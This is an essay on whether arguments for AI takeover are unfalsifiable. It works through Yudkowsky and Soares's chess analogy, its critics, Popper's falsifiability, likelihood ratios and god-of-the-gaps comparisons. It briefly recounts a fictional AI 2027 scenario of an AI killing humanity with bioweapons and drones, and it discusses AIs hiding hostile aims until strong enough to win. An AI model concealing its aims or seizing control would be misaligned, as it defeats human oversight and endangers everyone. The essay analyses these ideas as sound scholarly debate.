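# The charge that AI takeover arguments are unfalsifiable

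## The argument that a smarter AI would win by unknown means, and the complaint against it

Some AI researchers and writers think an AI far more capable than people could take control of the future against human wishes. They call this an AI takeover, whether or not humans survive it. They have in mind a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans, or than humanity together, at nearly every cognitive task that matters. Nobody has built one yet, so the case for takeover rests on argument, and critics attack the form of that argument as much as its content.

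The argument's best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a long story in which a fictional AI defeats humanity, but they offer it as an illustration. Their argument is outcome-level, meaning that they predict a real superintelligence would win but do not claim to know the steps. Critics reply that the argument lacks a mechanism, meaning a stated sequence of steps specific enough to check, and that without one nothing could ever show the claim to be wrong.

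### The chess example

The book's website answers the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program. A person playing against Stockfish can easily predict that it will win but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would be at least as good at chess as the program. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same holds for AIs that act in the world. As such systems get smarter, their particular actions become harder to foresee, but it becomes easier to foresee that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

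The gap in chess is very large. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum essay, gives the program a rating of 3700 on the Elo scale, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo formula, a lead of D points means that the stronger side should expect 10^(D/400) points for every point the weaker side scores. A lead of 818 gives about 111 to 1, and that is against the best human player at his peak. For a strong club player rated 1800 the same formula gives about 56,000 to 1. (Programs and people earn their ratings mostly against different opponents, so these odds are rough.)

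A novice can be confident of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. Suppose he writes down, at each turn, how likely he thinks each of Stockfish's possible moves is, and then plays a machine that picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. He expects the same moves from both opponents, yet he should expect to do far better against the random one. If the random machine makes a strange move, it is probably a blunder, but a strange move from Stockfish probably means that he has overlooked something. His belief that he will lose to Stockfish therefore reflects its skill, which his probabilities for single moves don't capture.

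In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what a weak chess player believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, given that he would guess the same move for either man in any position. Yudkowsky answered that the belief is a "testable, falsifiable prediction" that the game will end in a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a loss. In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. The prediction would fail if the friend were an expert driver who meant to go to the beach. Even in its earliest form, the argument needed a fact about what the agent wants as well as facts about what it can do.

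### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A future AI will be far better than humanity at steering events in the domains that matter for control of the world.
2. In a contest, a far better steerer usually gets its way, even when nobody can foresee its moves.
3. The AI's aims will conflict with human control.

So the AI will probably win, by means that nobody can name now.

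Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that an AI could win, and premise 3 is the claim that it would want to. Neither ability nor motive is enough for a takeover on its own, because an AI able to defeat humanity might never try, and people can switch off a hostile AI that lacks the ability. Someone who thinks the ability claim is 80 percent likely, and the motive claim 25 percent likely if the ability claim holds, should put the probability that both are true at 20 percent. That person could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares infer from Stockfish and still reject their conclusion.

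Yudkowsky states the two claims separately. In a six-minute talk to a general audience in 2023, whose text appears on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he first predicted that humanity would face "something smarter than us that does not want what we want". He then used Stockfish to explain why he could not describe the fight that would follow. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also separates the question of how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the aims its makers intend) from the question of whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. It treats both as open questions that the book does not settle.

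Chess supports premise 2, but only for chess. It also shows that premise 1 can be weaker than it sounds, since the essay on Stockfish's rating argues that the program beats every human without understanding every position better than every human does. But chess gives no reason to think that skill brings as large an advantage in the world at large as it does in a game with fixed rules, equal armies and no hidden information. Chess also provides no evidence about an AI's motives, since Stockfish's programmers built it to win and its opponents know that.

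Even in board games, an outcome-level judgement can go wrong. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, after it had won the first two games of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. He focused on how its games looked evenly balanced to human players until it won them. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and partly invalidated the post. Premise 2 includes the word "usually", so one lost game doesn't contradict it. But the episode shows that an observer can misjudge the size of a skill gap, or miss a weakness in the stronger player, even with several games as evidence, and there is no such evidence for a system that nobody has built.

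### How the complaint took shape

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He called the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" The only reply he reported was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

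Just before this, Andreessen had objected that the idea that AI will decide to kill people is a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and has no wants or goals. This objection denies premise 3, and it fits poorly with the charge of untestability. If people can know that AI will never have goals, then they can know that the motive claim is false, which means the claim can be tested. The essay is more consistent if read as making two objections to two different claims.

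Andreessen has a financial stake in the outcome. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, and TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Andreessen made the same kind of point about his opponents, writing that some of them "are paid to be doomers". Such interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't affect whether a hypothesis is testable. His later objections are more about what AI would be able to do. According to the summary of a 2026 interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he thinks the "messy reality of 8 billion people" will slow change more than either utopians or doomers expect.

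Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful version of the complaint in 2024. He was responding to MIRI's communications strategy, which aimed to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent if there was no global pause, while he put it below 20 percent. He was frustrated that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, which made their theories look unfalsifiable. He argued that a model good enough to support such sweeping claims should also yield some predictions about the nearer future that would help other people judge it.

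Barnett knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints are easier to predict than the points on the way, and thought it a cop-out. Others defended it by pointing out that nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is one in 2^60. Barnett granted that such cases exist, but replied that in each of them theory and experiment give strong grounds for expecting one particular end state, and he had seen no such grounds for AI. The chess example did not persuade him either, because it leaves several questions open: why only one side can win, why all humans count as one player and all AIs as the other, whether the AI wants to win at all, and whether winning means ending up with more resources than people have or killing everyone. The question of whether the AI wants to win is about its motive. The others are about whether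 anything like a chess match would take place, and premise 2 is of no use until someone answers them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) is a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work across the economy, and they begin by noting that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the dispute, though Barnett held the view before Mechanize existed. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and no testable ones about earlier systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They also call the book's method "more theology than science", because the book builds long chains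 of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist and explains its ideas in parables.

The quarrel has grown since. In October 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026), a Harvard psychologist, replied at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

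### Three complaints that travel together

Andreessen's few lines contain most of what later critics have said, but they run together complaints that have different answers.

One complaint is that the claim cannot be tested, because no possible observation would count against it. This is the charge of unfalsifiability in the strict sense, and it goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

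Another complaint is that the claim comes with no mechanism. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, whom Häggström (2026) quotes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that "nobody can actually tell you exactly what operations" machines would carry out to build machines smarter than people. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern. She doubts that the superior player assumed in the chess example will exist at all. Häggström answers that her reasoning would dismiss every technology not yet invented.

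A claim can lack a mechanism and still be testable. "Kasparov will win" names no moves, but an afternoon's play can refute it. Supplying a mechanism does not satisfy everyone, either. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, describes the steps in one of its two endings. An AI quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker quotes this at the top of his reply, under the heading "Really? Really?" His disbelief is reasonable when applied to this particular story. A story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has about a 35 percent chance of coming true, and every further detail lowers the figure. But many stories may lead to the same outcome, so the outcome can be more likely than any one of them, and a single story does not show how much more likely.

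A separate complaint, about ignorance, is that people who fear takeover treat the absence of a disproof as evidence, which Andreessen mocked in "You can't prove it won't happen!" Anyone who reasons that way is mistaken, but the outcome-level argument doesn't have to rely on that reasoning. A novice watching two equally strong grandmasters can predict neither the moves nor the winner, so his ignorance of the moves does nothing to support a prediction. Only his knowledge of a difference in skill can support one. Likewise, the argument about AI is as good as the independent evidence for premises 1 and 3. The complaint is fair against a defender who has no such evidence and points only to how unimaginable a superintelligence's plans would be.

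### Which claim each complaint attacks

The Mechanize essay has "unfalsifiable" in its title, but it is mostly about the goals AIs would acquire, not the unnamed moves by which they would win. According to S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the book covers those goals in chapters 4 and 5, why AIs would win in chapter 6, and how they might win in chapters 7 to 9. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers almost no research to show that present training methods produce alien motives. They argue that training a neural network resembles the way a human brain learns more than it resembles evolution, so developers largely get the motives they train for. Their most memorable example is a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He is clearly able to poison them, so the question is whether he wants to harm everyone or is being kind.

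The critics concede much of the claim about ability. They ask the reader to imagine many generations of genetic engineering for intelligence, and grant that the resulting humans "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". They do not say how, and do not seem to think they need to. This is premise 2, or very close to it. They object to the idea that AI will go from harmless to unstoppable in one leap. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and in which people notice faults and correct them. If they are right, the motive claim fails because developers will have had time to fix the motives, but an AI at the end of the process might still be able to win.

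The complaint about unnamed moves, by contrast, concerns the AI's ability. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, credits Pinker with the remark that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. That would apply equally to an AI known to be hostile. People who make this complaint want to know how an AI would use its intelligence to gain control of factories, armies and governments.

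Different evidence bears on the motive claim and the ability claim. A well-behaved chatbot may be evidence against the motive claim, but it does not show that a superintelligence would lose a fight. Proof that some weapon takes years to build would weaken the ability claim but not the motive claim. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post that largely sides with Mechanize, describes two replies open to a pessimist faced with friendly models: that a future superintelligence will be nothing like them, or that they are hiding what they want. Both replies protect the motive claim. To protect the ability claim, a pessimist can say that, whatever obstacle a critic names, a superintelligence would find some way around it that no human can foresee.

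## What makes a claim unfalsifiable, and which parts of the takeover claim are

If a superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle a critic names, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that it would win. Whether anything could count against that claim depends on how its defenders word it, because a small change in wording can change what would refute it.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) counted a system of statements as scientific only if experience could refute it. No observation could refute one of his examples, "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", but a dry day would refute "It will rain here tomorrow". He meant falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else, and he complained that critics kept mistaking it for a test of meaning. An unfalsifiable sentence can be meaningful and even true.

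People state the takeover claim and its denial in several ways, which come out differently under Popper's test.

| Version | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| There is some move by which an AI could defeat humanity. | A takeover | Nothing |
| For every human defence there is a move that beats it. | Nothing | Nothing |
| System S, if people build it and oppose it, will win. | S wins | S loses |
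| An AI will take over by the end of 2040. | A takeover by then | Reaching 2041 without one |
| An AI will take over some day. | A takeover | Nothing |
| No AI will ever take over. | Nothing | A takeover |

### "There is a winning move"

"There is a winning move" is what Popper called a strictly existential statement, meaning a statement of existence with no limit on where or when. His example was "There are white ravens". One white raven would prove it, but to refute it, someone would have to search the whole universe, past and future, and find none. Similarly, a critic who shows that an AI could not win by stealing nuclear weapons has ruled out only one move.

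Popper gave a stranger example in a later book, *Conjectures and Refutations* (quoted by a reader in reply to Pelle (2019), *Karl Popper*, a philosophy forum thread). It is the claim that some possible Latin verse would make the Devil appear if someone recited it in the right way at the right time and place. Popper was sure that this was false, though no observation could show it. He put the claim outside science so that he could reject it on other grounds. A critic can treat the claim that an AI would find some unnamed winning move in the same way, if he gives his grounds.

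Popper added that in a large enough universe, some theories of probability would make the spell's existence almost certain, whatever anyone observed. A defender of the takeover claim therefore needs some reason to think that winning strategies are common enough for an AI to find one. The vast number of possible strategies does not show that one of them must win, just as the vast number of Latin verses does not show that one of them is the spell.

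A claim that something exists becomes testable when it comes with enough detail. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict some of its properties. A defender of the takeover claim could similarly say what any winning move would have to include, such as control of the factories that make computer chips. Critics could then check whether an AI could get that control.

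Failed searches can also be evidence against the claim, though they never refute it. In his 1957 article *Between Analytic and Empirical*, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins imagined a mermaid living somewhere in a known region. A person who can explore a random tenth of the region has a one in ten chance of finding her, and that chance approaches zero as the region grows without limit. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a winning move exists and assumes, for simplicity, that there is at most one. If he examines a random tenth of all possible moves and none would win, he should lower his estimate to about 47 percent. If he examines nine tenths and none would win, he should lower it to about 9 percent. But nobody knows what fraction of the possible moves people have examined. Their sample also isn't random, because they can examine only the moves they think of, and the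 claim is about moves they would not think of.

### "For every defence there is a move that beats it"

This version is stronger because it is true only if there is a winning move against every defence that people might set up. Watkins called such sentences "all-and-some" statements and discussed an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". A sample that survives every liquid in the laboratory does not refute the statement, because someone may discover a solvent tomorrow. Nobody can prove it either, since finding a solvent for one substance settles only that case and there will always be substances that nobody has tried. Likewise, a defence that has held for ten years may fail in the eleventh, and an attacker who breaks one defence has shown nothing about the next.

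A claim that combines "every" and "some" becomes unfalsifiable when it sets no limit on where or when to look. Popper pointed out that "every toss that lands heads is followed immediately by tails" combines them too, yet a few minutes of tossing a coin will refute it. Without the word "immediately", the tails may come after any number of tosses, so no run of heads can refute the sentence. Watkins compared "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". A biographer can trace a person back to birth and look for a mother, but someone who has not met his soul-mate can always suppose that she is somewhere else. Watkins also imagined a researcher looking for a cure for a disease. She can be proved wrong if she believes that three years of hard work will find one, but no amount of failure can refute a belief that a cure merely exists.

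A defender can make a prediction testable by adding a time limit. For example, "System S will break this safeguard within six months" would be false if six months passed and System S had not broken the safeguard.

Mongin (1986), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, noted that Watkins's conclusion depends on there being infinitely many things to search. "There is a winning move" is testable in chess because a computer can try every line of play in a mate-in-three problem and establish that there is no solution if none exists. The moves open to an AI in the world can't all be checked this way because nobody has a list of them.

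Watkins called the grandest all-and-some statements "haunted-universe doctrines". One of them is determinism, the view that every event has a cause. A determinist who meets an event with no apparent cause concludes that science has not found the cause yet. A defender of the takeover claim reasons the same way if he treats every obstacle as proof only that his critic lacks imagination. Watkins took the subject further the next year in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958). In a forum thread of the same title, Banno (2020) remarked that existence claims without limits are typical of conspiracy theories. If investigators search every known military base and find no flying saucer, the believer says it is in a secret one.

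Watkins saw some value in these doctrines. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the testable hypothesis that gold is insoluble, so a chemist who believes the doctrine will keep trying to dissolve gold. Likewise, an engineer who believes that every defence has a weakness will keep attacking his own safeguards. That seems a sensible habit for anyone who guards something dangerous, but the doctrine is no reason to put the chance of takeover at 90 percent.

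Watkins also noted that the denial of an all-and-some statement can be neither proved nor refuted. For the takeover claim, the denial is "There is some defence that no AI could ever beat". Nobody can prove this, because a later AI may beat any defence that has held so far, or refute it, because there is always another defence to try. A critic who trusts that people will find such a defence is therefore making a claim no more testable than the takeover claim.

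### "System S, if built and opposed, will win"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought the natural sciences mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". The claim about system S has that form. Observing people build S, oppose it and beat it even once would refute the claim, even though its defenders cannot name one move S would make. The claim is also close to what Yudkowsky and Soares assert about a real superintelligence.

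But people have to build S and fight it to get the observation. Nobody should want to run this test, because if the claim is true, people will find out by losing control of the future.

The claim remains testable only if its defenders hold their definitions fixed. Suppose that S loses, and a defender replies that S cannot have been a superintelligence, since a superintelligence would have won. The defender is now defining a superintelligence as whatever wins, so no outcome could refute the claim. Popper admitted that people can always save a theory by changing a definition or adding an assumption, and he made it a rule of scientific method not to do so merely to escape refutation. Here, defenders would have to agree beforehand on a test for superintelligence other than winning, such as performance on a broad set of difficult tasks. They would also have to agree on what counts as opposing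 it, because half-hearted opposition that failed would prove little.

Critics who call the takeover claim untestable can mean different things. "There is a winning move" is untestable in principle, because no set of observations could refute it. The claim about system S is testable in principle, but the result would come too late to be useful. "Advanced AI could soon slip out of control" is vague, and its author could make it testable by giving a date, naming the systems and defining loss of control. Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis. For the claim about S the answer is simple, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to build S.

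### The claim about motive

The claim that an AI would want to take over is easier to test in its simplest form. If current training methods tend to produce aims that conflict with human control, researchers can look for those aims in existing systems. The claim becomes harder to test when its defenders add that an AI with hostile aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win, because both good and bad behaviour are then consistent with the claim.

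Popper had the same complaint about the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He thought that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict their theories, and that their apparent power to explain everything was a weakness. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied that Popper had not read Freud closely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Freud had written that phobias in people with normal sexual lives would refute his theory of anxiety. Grünbaum thought that Freud's theory was testable and that the evidence for it was bad. A critic of the takeover claim could make a similar mistake by assuming that nobody can test whether an AI is hiding its aims. Such an AI might act differently when it believes that nobody is watching, and researchers can try to make it believe that.

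Adding an assumption to save a theory is sometimes legitimate. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's physics predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the physics and supposed that there was another planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's physics and blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. Scientists often protect a good theory in this way, so it is unreasonable to expect pessimists about AI to abandon theirs because one chatbot is friendly. But Adams and Leverrier's assumption also predicted where astronomers would find the planet. Assuming that a friendly AI is hiding its hostility is similarly legitimate if researchers can derive from it something new to look for.

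### Probability and likelihood ratios

Most people on both sides say that takeover is likely or unlikely rather than certain or impossible, and strictly speaking no observation refutes a claim about probability. Popper saw this as a serious difficulty for his own account of falsifiability. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of coming up heads twenty times in a row, so such a run does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Physicists give up such hypotheses anyway. Popper called this practical falsification, and it rests on a decision to treat very improbable results as ruled out.

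People cannot test a forecast of AI takeover through repeated trials, as they can with a coin toss, because the century happens only once. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 5 percent could still maintain after a takeover that the unlikely outcome had occurred, and he might be right. If the charge of unfalsifiability means that no observation would strictly contradict a forecast, it applies equally to the optimists' forecasts.

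A better question is how far an observation should move a person from one theory towards another. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true, and it works by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person puts the risk of takeover at 1 percent a year, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and five years pass without a takeover. The probability of this is 0.99^5, or about 0.951, on the higher estimate and 0.999^5, or about 0.995, on the lower. The ratio is 0.956, so someone who began by giving the two estimates even odds should now give the higher one about 49 percent. The five years are weak evidence against the higher estimate, and it would be a mistake to call them either a refutation or no evidence at all. It would take about 77 years without a takeover to move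 even odds to two to one against the higher estimate. A takeover in any one year would be much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as probable on the higher estimate as on the lower.

Bolder forecasts are easier to disconfirm. If someone had put the risk at 50 percent a year, the probability of surviving five years would have been about 3 percent on that theory. An onlooker who began with even odds between that theory and the 0.1 percent theory should now give the 50 percent theory a probability of about 3 percent.

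Even the figure of 49 percent may exaggerate what survival has shown so far. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come with superintelligence, which nobody has built, so both they and their opponents expect no takeover before it arrives. The likelihood ratio for those years is therefore close to 1, and surviving them should barely change anyone's view. A longer period of survival could be stronger evidence. If the century ends with no global pause and no extinction, that outcome will have been about four times as probable on Barnett's highest figure for extinction, 20 percent, as on the lowest he attributed to people at MIRI, 80 percent. Someone who started at even odds between the two figures would then be 80 percent confident in Barnett's.

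To learn anything sooner, people need observations on which the rival theories' predictions differ more. Whether takeover theorists have ever supplied any is a separate question.

### Whether the critics' own hypothesis is better tested

Olle Häggström, who defended speculation about future technology against Hattiangadi, had made a related complaint in 2017. He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little Popper, accepts a preferred hypothesis by default, and demands that the other side prove its case. He had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had dismissed the evidence that people might build superintelligence this century, saying it showed only a "mere logical possibility".

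Häggström set out two hypotheses. The first is that superintelligence is out of reach of human technology before 2100 except by extreme luck. The second is that it is within reach if progress continues unhampered. His colleagues treated the first like "all swans are white", to be believed until someone produced a counterexample, in this case a working superintelligence. Häggström imagined an opponent who instead assumes the second until someone exhibits a definite barrier, such as a mathematical proof that finding a design would require searching an impossibly large number of candidates. Both sides apply Popper's idea of falsification, but neither gives a reason for starting with the hypothesis it chose.

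Dubhashi answered that he also did not worry about CERN's particle collider creating a black hole and destroying the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published detailed arguments that this risk was small, and that nothing comparable existed for AI.

Häggström's point about method seems right, since Popper's logic doesn't determine which hypothesis people should believe while they wait for evidence. But it gives the takeover claim only limited support, because his two hypotheses are about whether superintelligence will arrive. A person can accept the second while doubting that such a system would try to take over or would succeed. Treating the two hypotheses alike means asking for evidence on both, not giving each a 50 percent probability.

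In a forum discussion of Barnett's complaint, one participant held that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. On this view, calling theory X unfalsifiable only means that X and its rival Y predict the same things, so Y is unfalsifiable too. An opponent offered the second coming of Jesus as a counterexample. If Jesus returns tomorrow, the theory that he will never return is refuted, but if he does not, neither theory is. The opponent then imagined three theories about the sky. One implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Looking at the sky can refute either of the first two but never the third.

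The first participant replied that anyone who believes in the second coming must give some chance to its happening tomorrow, so each day without it is very slight evidence against the belief. The theory that allows the sky to be any colour also becomes less probable when the sky is seen to be blue, if its rival implies that it is blue. For example, if an onlooker thinks the two theories equally likely, and the permissive theory gives blue a probability of one half while the rival gives it certainty, seeing a blue sky lowers the probability of the permissive theory from one half to one third.

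They were using "falsifiable" in two senses. In Popper's sense, which is the usual one and which Barnett was entitled to use, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The other sense concerns how well an observation distinguishes between two theories, which is more useful to someone deciding what to believe. The strict sense can also rule out too much. As the first participant pointed out, the main theories in cosmology give almost any sequence of observations some minute probability, and nobody rejects them for that. Part of Barnett's complaint still holds, because a theory that spreads its probability over every outcome gains little support when one of them happens, and its defenders should not claim much credit.

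### Unfalsifiable and false

An unfalsifiable claim can have a falsifiable denial. Nobody can refute "There are white ravens", but a single white raven would refute "There are no white ravens". Some defenders argue that unfalsifiability can never count against a claim, because the claim's denial would be unfalsifiable too and it would be absurd to hold this against both. That argument works for all-and-some statements, but not in general.

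The conclusion is still mostly right, because whether people can test a claim is a different matter from whether it is true. Great confidence in a claim that is hard to check should arouse suspicion, since the person who holds it has had few chances to discover a mistake. But indirect evidence can justify such confidence. Astronomers are sure that the Sun will swell into a red giant in some five billion years, because they have observed many stars at different ages and tested the physics in other ways. Someone who is 95 percent sure of takeover needs support of that kind for each premise, as does someone who is 99 percent sure that there is no danger.

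### The objection that nobody can predict discoveries

Followers of the physicist David Deutsch use another of Popper's arguments against forecasts about AI. Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. He argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict scientifically what they will only discover later, because they would then know it already. So nobody can predict the course of history. Deutsch's followers conclude that a forecast such as *AI 2027* is prophecy, however many numbers it contains.

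One of them illustrates this with Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up. He took a last look at why his approach had failed and suddenly saw how to make it work. The argument is that nobody was better placed than Wiles to judge how near the proof was, yet he was badly wrong within hours of finding it, so people who estimate the distance to human-level AI must be at least as bad at judging it.

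The example proves less than that. Wiles was deciding whether to continue, not estimating a probability. Even if he had put his chances that day at 5 percent, one success would not show that the estimate was foolish. The example also conflates predicting what a discovery will contain with predicting that someone will make it. No one in 1990 could have written Wiles's proof, but a mathematician could reasonably have expected that somebody would prove the theorem one day. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about chess. He agrees that nobody can state the ideas a superintelligence would use, so Popper's argument doesn't count against him on that point.

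A critic of the objection also cited Dmitri Mendeleev, who successfully used his periodic table to predict properties of the natural world. The Deutschian writer answered that the discovery was the periodic pattern itself, and that the predictions only followed from it. He volunteered the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions in 1933, and said that Szilard already knew of the relevant discoveries, so the rest was largely engineering. He admitted that he might seem to be moving the goalposts. He does seem to be, because if every discovery that someone predicts is reclassified as engineering afterward, the claim that nobody can predict discoveries is itself unfalsifiable.

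Popper's argument does have force against forecasts with dates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that long-range prophecies are possible only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system has these properties, which human society lacks. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Both criticisms apply to anyone who predicts the year of superintelligence by extending a line on a graph. It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond such forecasts. The philosopher McDonough holds that it refutes certain forms of historicism, specifically "scientific" ones, but this falls far short of refuting every expectation about the future.

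If the objection succeeded completely, it would also rule out forecasts by the people who make it. Another of Deutsch's followers argues that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, but then predicts that AI systems will remain tools and will not cause lasting unemployment. These predictions depend on future discoveries as much as the pessimists' do.

The claim about system S depends less on predicting discoveries than a dated forecast does, because it leaves open when, or whether, anyone will build S. But a struggle against S might last for years, and people would make discoveries during it too. Anyone sure that S would win is assuming that none of those discoveries would overcome S's advantage, without being able to know what they would be.

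## The comparison with magic and the god of the gaps

Critics who find the takeover claim hard to test often compare it to belief in magic or in God. The most precise version compares it to god-of-the-gaps reasoning, which treats a gap in current knowledge as evidence for a powerful agent that fills it.

Henry Drummond, a Scottish evangelist who lectured on natural science, complained in *The Ascent of Man* (1894) about believers who searched the sciences for gaps to fill with God. Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist lay preacher, took up the complaint in *Science and Christian Belief* (1955) and warned that such gaps tend to shrink. Both men believed in God but objected to resting that belief on what scientists had not yet explained.

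Isaac Newton could not show that the planets would stay in their orbits forever despite pulling on one another, and he suggested that God would eventually have to correct their orbits. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the most troublesome irregularities, those of Jupiter and Saturn, by gravity alone. But Newton's inference was weak even before Laplace's work. The mathematics for the problem did not exist yet, so Newton would have lacked an explanation whether or not God was adjusting the orbits. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so his ignorance supported neither view. This kind of reasoning also leaves the agent with less to do each time science advances. The gaps were poor evidence for God, though this does not show that there is no God.

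A bad argument for takeover can follow the same steps. Its defender reasons that because nobody knows the limits of intelligence, an AI will exceed any limit a critic proposes, and so will find a way to win. When the critic shows that one route is closed, the defender proposes another that nobody has examined. The first inference is mistaken, because not knowing where the limit is gives no more reason to expect it far above the cleverest human than just above.

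### What the critics argue

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk to programmers in Zagreb that he published as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site Idle Words. He calls belief in superintelligence a religion, though he does not mention the god of the gaps. He says its followers imagine building a machine with God's attributes instead of starting from God, so even atheists can have the comforts of faith. He recommends judging them from outside, by their style and surroundings. In his example, strangers in robes come to the door and argue brilliantly that a UFO is on its way, and a sensible person still concludes that they belong to a cult. In support, he cites an essay by Scott Alexander, who had noticed that a crank history would convince him completely and the rebuttal would then convince him just as completely.

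This is reasonable advice for people who cannot judge an argument for themselves, but it would also make them reject strange claims that are true. In the same talk, Cegłowski describes how physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. That worry also sounds like one a doomsday cult would have. The physicists settled it by calculation, which they could do because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

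Barnett and colleagues are more specific about the resemblance. When they called the book's method theology, they meant more than that it was wrong. They would not apply the word to belief in a flat Earth, which at least starts from things people have seen. *In Algorithms We Trust* (Schradle, 2020), a religious studies article, argues that enthusiasm for AI is a modern form of magical thinking. Its main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who promised that people would merge with machines and escape death. Schradle also doubts that religion, science and magic have firm boundaries, so he is not refuting a belief when he calls it magical.

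In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, lists five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI. He finds no evidence for any of them, so he concludes that the fear is closer to religion than to science. One of the assumptions is that intelligence can grow without limit. Kelly argues that every other physical quantity seems to have a limit, and he asks why human beings could not already be at or near the limit of intelligence.

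The neuroscientist Erik Hoel traced the whole disagreement to two pictures of intelligence in a 2017 essay, which he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. In the picture he calls "deistic", intelligence is a single scale that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something near omniscience. In the evolutionary picture, which he prefers, each kind of intelligence suits certain problems and is worse at others as a result. Hoel grants that the far end of the scale can be defined, since Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its total performance over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. But he thinks nobody could build a machine that scores extremely high on this measure, just as no organism could at once be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

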